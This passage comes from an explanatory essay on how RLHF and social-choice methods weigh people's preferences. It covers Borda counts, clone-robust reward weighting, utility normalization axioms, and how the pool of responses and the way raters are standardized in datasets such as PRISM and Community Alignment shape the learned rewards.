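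*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard RLHF uses this rule implicitly, because a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to everybody's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count if the pairs are drawn uniformly. So a developer who never normalizes anyone's rewards has still chosen a reference set. The paper also shows that a response's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of the pool that the response matches or beats for each person, averaged over people.

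They tested this on options numbered from 0 to 1, with two equally common kinds of judge. Both kinds value an option below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, one kind values an option at twice its number and the other values it at zero. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, but the learned reward closely followed the Borda count instead. The options at 0.9 and 0.4 have the same Borda count, 0.5.

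In their main hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority needs this information badly, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out.

Whether this happens depends on the other responses in the pool. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and rank the answers with and without the grant next to each other, while the other 20% have low incomes and rank every other response between the two. In a uniform pool of m responses, the gap between the two answers is 1/m for each high-income user and 1 − 1/m for each low-income user. The answer with the grant wins if the pool contains at least six responses. A varied pool can therefore make the Borda count sensitive to strong preferences,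 but only if it contains suitable responses.

The result extends to uneven pools. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a response's Borda score relative to the distribution that generates the comparison candidates. Gölz and colleagues write it as

Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y),

where μ(y) is the share of response y in the pool and p(x ≻ y) is the chance that a randomly chosen person, judging with some noise, prefers x to y. They use it to construct a case in which a common third response reverses the ranking of two others.

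For an example with moderate numbers, suppose 90% of people give X, Y and Z utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and 10% give them 0, 1 and 0. Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by 5. X has a higher average utility than Y, 0.18 against 0.10, and wins 66% of their direct comparisons. But Y beats Z 10.5% of the time, while X beats Z only 6.6% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers Y to Z. Once Z makes up more than about 80% of the pool, Y gets a higher reward than X.

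The reversal does no harm if the model can write Z, which has the highest average utility of the three. It matters when training keeps the model close to its original behaviour and the original model almost never wrote Z. With Z effectively ruled out, training favours Y over X. Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of Z in a uniform pool would have the same effect as a large μ(Z).

An uneven pool can do only limited damage if the model is free to write anything. Suppose people would choose the worst possible response over the best one only 1% of the time. The theorem then implies that the Borda winner has at least about 1/5.5 of the highest possible average utility, whatever the pool. This bound doesn't hold when training restricts the model. It also fails if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena,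 a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes and samples new and highly ranked models more often.

They favour Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a training method based on the same majority lotteries as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. It uses each pair's win rate separately, so comparing one pair more often makes the estimate of that pair's win rate more accurate without giving the pair more weight. Under the same assumption about people's choices, the method achieves an average utility of at least 1/2.34 of the best available, even when training restricts the model.

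### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have studied duplicates since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them doesn't change the result, except that a remaining clone may win in place of the one removed. The Borda count is not independent of clones. In the example of Ana and Ben, both people rank A and C next to each other, so A and C are clones, and adding C turned a tie into a win for A.

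This definition needs no measure of similarity, but it allows clones to be very different. A and C can be clones even if Ben considers C far worse than A, as long as he ranks nothing between them. The definition becomes harder to meet as the number of people grows, since a single unusual ranking is enough to stop two alternatives from counting as clones.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) therefore measures how close two candidates are to being clones, for example by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. Averaged over all pairs of m candidates, this share is always (m − 2)/m, which is about 97% for 64 responses.

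The well-known voting rules instant-runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze are independent of perfect clones. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, none of them is always independent of approximate clones, however close the approximation, but this is a worst-case result. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating juries, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner.

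### Armstrong's axioms

Stuart Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord looked for a principled normalization for an agent that is unsure which utility function to follow. Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found none that was better than the others in every way. His reference set is the agent's possible policies, which he weights equally unless there is another distribution to use. He compares five measures of spread: the range, the standard deviation, the best score minus the mean, the mean minus the worst score, and the "mean difference", which is the average gap between the scores of two randomly drawn policies.

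All five vary continuously with the scores and ignore how policies are labelled. All five also violate IIA and can reward lying about one's preferences. They differ on four further axioms:

| Measure of spread | Reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus worst | No | No | Yes | Yes |
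| Mean difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Reflection requires a utility function and its opposite to have the same spread. Cloning indifference requires the spread to stay the same when we remove a policy that has the same score as another policy under every utility function. Only the range satisfies cloning indifference, because removing a duplicate doesn't change the best and worst scores but usually changes the mean.

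Under the irrelevance axioms, distinguishing two cases should not affect anyone's weight if the difference between them does not affect anyone's utility, such as whether the light from a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer. The weak axiom applies when these two cases are the only possibilities, and the strong axiom applies when something else could also happen.

The standard deviation fails the strong axiom. Suppose one of two decisions will come up, with equal probability. Only Eva cares about the first and only Finn cares about the second, and each decision is between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1 to the person who cares. Across the four possible policies, Eva's and Finn's expected scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose that if the second decision comes up, the star will look red or blue with equal probability. A policy can choose differently for each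 colour, so there are eight policies, and in half of them Finn gets his way for only one colour. His standard deviation falls to 0.18, so his weight rises by 41% relative to Eva's, even though the range of each person's expected scores is still 0.5.

Armstrong considers this failure a big worry because it means we can't ignore irrelevant facts when we describe a problem. But the failure comes from measuring the spread over whole policies. The broad method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer measures the spread within each decision, so two cases with a probability of one quarter each contribute as much to Finn's average variance as one case with a probability of one half.

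The range does best on these axioms, but a commenter on Armstrong's post made the familiar objection that it lets remote possibilities determine behaviour. Another comment was that nobody can list every policy, so a usable method should work from a sample. That favours the variance, because a sample can easily miss the extremes.

One suggestion in the comments avoids a reference set by giving a dollar the same value under every utility function. Its proposer then found that this fails if each further dollar is worth less than the last. An extra dollar then adds more to a utility function that gets less money, so equalizing the value of a dollar reduces that function's weight. It then gets even less money, until it gets none.

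### From a random policy to a random dictator

Although the range satisfied the most axioms, Armstrong found another rule, mean-max, more appealing. It scales each utility function so that the gap between its best policy and a random policy is 1. He reasons that an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best, while the worst possible outcome has no comparable significance. This is Sepielli's rule with policies as the options, so it has the same problem that two people with mirror-image preferences can get very different weights.

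Mean-max depends heavily on how we count duplicates. With one copy each of A, B and D, the gap between the best option and the mean is 5 for Ana and 1.67 for Ben, so one of his points is worth three of hers. With ten copies of D, his gap grows to 3.42 and one of his points is worth only 1.5 of hers.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong doubts that a random policy is well defined. If an agent acts by typing, a random string is more likely to match a short command than a long one, but that is no reason to count the short command's outcome more. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, we could give the two options equal probability or count each of the twenty choices separately. A random policy also does things that no utility function recommends, as when a language model draws text uniformly at random and produces gibberish.

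His replacement is a random dictator: pick one utility function at random, according to its probability, and follow its best policy. This serves only as the baseline for the scale. Each utility function is rescaled to

(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(rd)) / (uᵢ(bestᵢ) − uᵢ(rd)),

where uᵢ(rd) is its expected score under the random dictator and uᵢ(bestᵢ) is its score for its own best policy. The agent then maximizes the probability-weighted sum, so it can still choose a compromise. Suppose each of n people gives 1 to a different favourite, 0 to everyone else's favourite and 0.5 to a shared second choice. A random dictator would never choose the compromise, but its normalized total is the highest whenever n is more than 2.

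In effect, the reference set is now the list of people's favourites. Ana's favourite is A and Ben's is B, so the random dictator gives her 5 on average and him 0.5. One of his points therefore counts as much as ten of hers, and A and B tie. Adding D, E or any number of copies of them changes nothing, because they are nobody's favourites. However, if two people are equally likely to be chosen as dictator and have different favourites, those favourites will always tie, as they do under range normalization with only two options. Using this rule means assuming that each person would lose equally if the other got their way.

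The new rule also counts popular preferences twice, as Armstrong acknowledges. Suppose one utility function has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each gives 1 to its own best policy and 0 to the other's. The random dictator follows the first function 90% of the time, so the gap between the best policy and the baseline is 0.1 for the first function and 0.9 for the second. Dividing the probabilities by these gaps gives weights of 9 and 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The agent would then reject a compromise that scores 0.98 on the first function and 0.9 on the second, although it would accept the same compromise under range normalization.

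A comment on the post points out that people could also manipulate the baseline by naming a false favourite. Suppose Ana values an option F at 9.9, slightly below A, and Ben values it at −20. If Ana claims to value F at 10.1, the random dictator's average for Ben falls from 0.5 to −9.5, and his weight falls to 1/21 of what it was. A then beats B easily. A also beats F, because Ben's hatred of F still outweighs the small preference Ana claimed for F over A, so Ana gets her true favourite without risking F.

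### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) also compares each policy with a random one, but defines the comparison geometrically. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all feasible policies form the occupancy polytope, a solid with flat faces. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies they like no better. Adding up these scores across people extends the Borda count to infinitely many options. Stretching or shifting a person's rewards doesn't change their scores, because it doesn't change how they rank policies.

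Alamdari and colleagues also propose a fairer rule, max-quantile, which maximizes the lowest score that anyone gives. They prove that the policy at the solid's centre of gravity gets a score of at least 1/e, about 37%, from everyone, whatever their preferences are.

This bound can't be improved, because it is tight when each person wants to avoid a different action. They illustrate this with people who each want a different action, but that example doesn't work, because if there are many such people, an equal mixture of the actions gets about 63% from each of them.

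They tested the rules on a simulated agent that can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. People cared about different warehouses and penalized incidents on different scales. The table shows the Gini index of people's range-normalized results, where 0 means perfect equality.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.20 |
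| Highest reward for the worst-off person | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The rules in the first two rows used rewards on different scales, so their poor results are unsurprising. Alamdari and colleagues didn't test the sum of range-normalized rewards, which would also have removed the difference in scale. The experiment therefore doesn't show that volume works better than the range.

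Volume also depends on how many actions the designer lists. Suppose there is one state, and Ana wants action A while Ben wants action B. The policies form a line from always A to always B, and max-quantile chooses each action half the time. If the designer lists A twice, under two names, the line becomes a triangle, and most of its area consists of policies that choose B less than half the time. A policy can therefore choose B less than half the time and still be in the top half of Ben's ranking, and max-quantile now chooses A 71% of the time. With A listed under ten names, it chooses A 93% of the time. Maximizing the lower of their two range-normalized scores chooses A 50% of the time in every case.

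Irrelevant distinctions have a similar effect. With one state and two actions, Ana gives a score of 75% to a policy that chooses A three quarters of the time. If the state splits into two equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of a star, the same behaviour gets 87.5%, because a random policy is less likely to favour A strongly in both. So using volume means assuming that the designer's list of states and actions divides the world correctly.

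### Sharing weight among near-duplicates

A developer could correct for duplicates instead of accepting the measure the data happens to have. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely change the learned rewards, provided the comparisons accurately reflect people's preferences. They prove that standard reward learning doesn't meet this requirement and propose a version that does.

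Their method places each response in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. When fitting the reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. The learned reward then ranks responses by a weighted win rate,

Σ_y w(y) p(x ≻ y),

where w(y) is the weight of response y. This is the Borda score again, with w in place of the sampling distribution μ.

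In a demonstration, Procaccia and colleagues used the language model gpt-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Standard reward learning ranked romance highest on the original data but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. The researchers built the data to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how common such duplicates are in practice.

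The correction limits the influence of copies, but the response they copy can still change the outcome. Suppose A, B and C each occupy a third of the space. Paraphrases of C then share its third, so Ana's and Ben's gaps stay close to 0.67 and 0.33 however many paraphrases there are. A still wins, but it would tie with B if C weren't in the data.

The method requires three things. First, the developer must supply a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts). Second, responses that are close together must have similar rewards for every person. Two recipes that differ only in whether they contain peanuts may have nearly identical embeddings but very different rewards for someone with a peanut allergy. Third, the developer must decide which responses count as possible.

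Moving this boundary can change the weights a lot. Suppose three responses lie on a line at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the space runs from 0 to 1, their weights are 45%, 10% and 45%. If it runs from 0 to 2, they are 22.5%, 5% and 72.5%, because all the added space is closest to the third response. The Paris test used a unit cube with as many dimensions as the embeddings, and most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any text that anyone would write. Procaccia and colleagues report similar results for other choices of space.

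Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that these weights can differ greatly between neighbours. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, a response in one corner of a unit square has a weight of 37.5%. When a near-duplicate is added a tenth of a unit away, the near-duplicate gets 39.5% and the original drops to 2.5%. If the two were identical, they would split the weight equally.

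With accurate win rates this hardly matters, because near-duplicates perform almost identically against all other responses, so only their combined weight counts. It matters more when each response appears in only one comparison, which is common in practice, because a single noisy judgement about the new response would then count almost sixteen times as much as one about the original.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead draw a ball of fixed radius around each item. Every point inside at least one ball carries the same weight, which is split equally among the items whose balls contain it. Very close neighbours get nearly equal weights, and adding a duplicate barely affects items more than two radii away. The method also doesn't require a boundary for the space. They designed it mainly for combining test scores from overlapping benchmark tasks, but it could weight responses too.

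Berriaud and Wattenhofer also prove that no method can have every property we might want. Suppose one item is far away and three others are close together. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems natural for the group to get half the weight, the third item to get a quarter, and each of the close pair to get an eighth. But as the group shrinks towards a single point, all three become near-duplicates and should have nearly equal weights. They choose to treat near-duplicates equally, and so let a group's total weight change somewhat when it gains a member.

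The developer still has to choose the radius. If it is too small, the balls around two paraphrases don't overlap, so each paraphrase counts in full. If it is too large, responses that people see as real alternatives share their weight as if they were copies.

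## Which responses and prompts people were asked to judge

Giving near-duplicates less weight changes how much each response in the data counts, but it can't add responses that nobody was shown. The people who collect the preference data choose the prompts and responses, so they fix much of the reference set before anyone chooses a formula.

### Responses too alike to reveal disagreement

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four responses. One response was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three to express different values, one at each end of a dimension and one in between. Most sets used one of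 two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

People within every country disagreed widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and a judge built on GPT-4o placed the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

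Developers usually collect preferences by sampling a few responses independently and asking people to choose among them. Averaged over the models, only 15% of such sets of four contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival one. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably raise these shares. Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which a response becomes less likely if the set already contains one like it. They implement this with a prompt that asks one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". With this prompt, 60% of sets contained a traditional response and 53% contained a survival one.

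They also tested whether the change helps a model learn. The judge, told to favour one value, picked the best of four responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained Llama models on its picks. They changed only the responses, keeping the same prompts and judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. The figures are for an eight-billion-parameter model trained directly on chosen and rejected responses.

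| Value the judge favoured | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. They helped even with secular and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because the judge's preferences only show when the responses contrast. When several responses tied for best, the researchers chose one arbitrarily, so some of the training data records preferences the judge didn't have.

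The evidence that independent samples hide disagreement is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. The remedy was tested with a judge in place of people, and its sampling prompt asked for variety in values, which the test also measured. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the same benefit for other kinds of preference, so someone who mainly cares about humour might gain nothing.

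The survey also shows how real people's measured preferences depend on the set of responses they choose from. Americans chose the default Llama response 61% of the time, and Indians 35%. This response usually expressed secular or self-expression values, so many sets offered two options at the same end of the scale. Counting these choices shifts the measured preferences towards self-expression. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices from their main analysis, which keeps the options balanced but discards more than half of the American choices.

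### What a narrow pool does to the weights

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Jana gives a response 10 points if it speaks to her faith and 1 point if it is brief. Karim doesn't mind whether it mentions faith, but gives 5 points to a detailed response. Half the responses are brief and half are detailed, whether or not they mention faith. Variance normalization then gives these results:

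| Share of responses that mention faith | Jana's standard deviation | Karim's standard deviation | Jana's normalized preference for brief | Karim's normalized preference for detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 2.02 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5.02 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If no response mentions faith, Jana's minor preference for brevity counts as much as Karim's preference for detail, which is all he cares about, and the two tie. If half the responses mention faith, Karim easily gets the detailed answer he wants, and Jana gets one that addresses her faith.

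The middle row roughly matches the survey's finding for traditional values. If each response independently has a 4% chance of mentioning faith, about 15% of sets of four contain at least one that does. In the other 85% of sets, Jana's weight depends on brevity alone under narrow normalization.

Normalization magnifies the reward model's errors just as it magnifies minor preferences. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. They then make up half of the measured variance in Jana's rewards if no response mentions faith, but only 1% if half of the responses do.

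Computing the spread later over a more varied set doesn't solve the problem. A reward model trained only on comparisons between secular answers has no information about Jana's faith, so it would probably still give her a small spread.

Negatively correlated sampling solves this part of the problem, but it doesn't produce a neutral reference set. In the table, it would raise Jana's standard deviation and leave Karim's unchanged, because the sampling prompt makes responses vary in values but not in length. A developer could use the varied responses to learn what people want and then compute the spreads over a different set, such as responses the model is likely to write.

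Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. The first set of options in each conversation also includes a default response. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so a developer can compare these people's spreads over a common set. But a model wrote the shared prompts, and the researchers told it to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Someone who cares intensely about politics may look nearly indifferent on these prompts. Participants could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but those differed from person to person.

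### When people write their own prompts

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The full sample still has too many white, Western and educated people to represent the world.

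Participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn.

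The spread of ratings within a participant's own conversations depends partly on what that person asked, so these ratings are less suited to measuring how strongly people feel than they seem. Suppose Lena and Marco have identical preferences. Both would rate two answers to a cooking question 60 and 70, and two answers to a question about abortion 20 and 80. Lena asks five cooking questions and one about abortion, while Marco does the reverse. If we average the variances within each question, Lena's standard deviation is 13.1 and Marco's is 27.5. Dividing by these makes each of Lena's points count 2.1 times as much as one of Marco's.

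This can change which response wins. Suppose Nora has a standard deviation of 20 and prefers response Y to X by 10 points, while Lena and Marco both prefer X to Y by 10. X wins by 0.76 to 0.50 if a developer combines Nora's normalized rewards with Lena's, but Y wins by 0.50 to 0.36 if the developer combines them with Marco's.

The quota of two conversations of each type limits such differences but doesn't remove them, because people still choose the subjects. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and that older people discussed elections more than younger people did. Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region. A group's choice of subjects could therefore give it more or less weight, although people from many backgrounds contributed to every topic.

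The length of a conversation can also affect a participant's weight. Kirk and colleagues found that scores varied less in later turns, when both answers came from the same model. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 in the first turn and 10 in every later turn, and the average score stays the same. A participant who stops after two turns then has an overall standard deviation of 17.3, while one who continues for ten turns has 12.4 and so gets 39% more weight after normalization.

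A developer could instead fit a reward model for each person and compute the spread of everyone's rewards over the same prompts. This would give Lena and Marco equal weights if the reward models were accurate. But Lena's model would have to predict her views on contested subjects from a single conversation.

The mix of prompts also affects what a group appears to prefer, even before rewards are normalized. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often participants preferred one to another, which ignores how far apart the scores were. One model, zephyr-7b, did well in conversations about controversies but not in those where participants could talk about anything, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that the same participants can rank models differently when the prompts change. Rankings from only 100 people were very noisy,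 so some of the differences that Kirk and colleagues report between regions may be due to chance.

### Standardizing each rater's scores

Two people who agree about a response may still give it different scores on a slider. The usual correction is to subtract each rater's mean score and divide by that rater's standard deviation. This is variance normalization, with the items that the rater judged as the reference set. Subtracting the mean affects the totals only when different people rate different items.

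Researchers have closely studied standardizing raters' scores in machine translation, where raters score translated sentences from 0 to 100. In 2022, the organizers of an annual translation contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had raters for six language pairs score a shared calibration set of about 100 sentences. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that raters used the scale very differently. One never gave a score below 52, while most others for the same language pair gave some scores below 25. Because they scored the same sentences, this difference came from the raters, and standardizing should correct it. However, standardizing can't change the shape of a rater's score distribution, and some raters put most of their scores near the two ends of the scale.

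Standardizing can also exaggerate tiny movements of the slider. Another rater gave every sentence a score between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. One point is about six pixels on some screens, but after standardizing, one point from this rater counts as much as 26 points from someone with a standard deviation of 20.

When raters see different items, standardizing their scores may remove real differences between the items. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives the example of a rater who scores four sentences 25, 50, 50 and 75, so a 50 standardizes to 0. If one of the sentences scored 50 is replaced, the other's standardized score rises to 0.39 when the new sentence is scored 0 and falls to −0.39 when it is scored 100, even though the rater's opinion of the remaining sentence hasn't changed.

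Knowles recalculated the contest's rankings for 2018 to 2020 to see how much this matters. When raters scored sentences within longer passages, a batch usually couldn't include every translation system, and removing the lowest-ranked system changed the order of the others in 18 of 25 rankings. When raters scored separate sentences, nearly every batch included every system, and the same removal changed the order of the others in only 4 of 21 rankings. These changes are failures of menu independence, though many merely swapped two systems with similar scores.

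*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) still standardizes each rater's scores and finds that raw and standardized scores rank systems differently.

Even when everyone rates the same items, standardizing can erase real differences in how strongly people feel. Someone who rates every response between 60 and 70 may be cautious with the slider, or may find all the responses about equally good. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) did not standardize the ratings in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* for a similar reason. Their participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to result from another. The researchers argue that someone who never goes above 95 has decided not to call anything certain, and that the analysis should preserve that decision.

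The argument is stronger for probabilities than for preferences. A probability of 100% means the same to everyone, and Kamath and colleagues gave participants a guide to the scale and practice questions with feedback. People can interpret "perfect" on PRISM's slider differently. Raw PRISM scores therefore give extra influence to people who habitually use the whole slider, but standardizing the scores reduces the influence of people who really see large differences.

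### Raters who adjust the scale to what they see

How a rater uses the scale may also depend on the items shown. In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, in which a rating is a weighted average of the item's percentile rank in the set and its position between the set's worst and best items. Such a rating combines something like a win rate against the items shown with range normalization, so copies in the set can affect it too.

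Suppose such a rater values three responses at 4, 5 and 6, and three others at 0, 5 and 10. If the rater sees each set separately, both sets get ratings at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. The raw ratings then don't show how much more widely the values in the second set differ, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving the ratings unnormalized.

Recent evidence for this effect is mixed. The contest's organizers wrote that judges "calibrate" how they use the scale to the quality of the translations they see. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, a 2025 paper on rating how subjective texts are, one annotator reported giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. That fits the theory, but it is one person's impression rather than a controlled test.

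Knowles and Lo found that raters gave the same translated sentence a slightly lower score after seeing worse translations around it, whereas the theory predicts a higher score. Because the sentences came from the same document, the worse translations may have made the sentence itself harder to follow or seem less accurate.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a pattern that fits the theory, though in language models. The models' ratings followed a straighter line when they rated many outcomes together than when they rated outcomes one at a time. The paper did not test whether this also happens on a wider rating scale or one with fixed reference points.

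PRISM offers indirect evidence that people don't fully adjust their scores to the answers in front of them. Participants' scores were closer together in later turns, when they rated two similar answers from one model, than when they rated four answers from different models. If they had used the same stretch of the slider for every set of answers, the gap between the best and worst scores would have been equally wide in both cases. The narrower gap suggests that they kept some standard from one turn to the next.

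Knowles suggested a shared calibration set before the 2022 contest used one. Such a set would give every rater's scale a common basis. But if raters adjust their scales even partly, the spread of their scores on that set may not apply to the rest of their work. Knowles raises this concern for cases where the calibration items differ from the others a rater judges.
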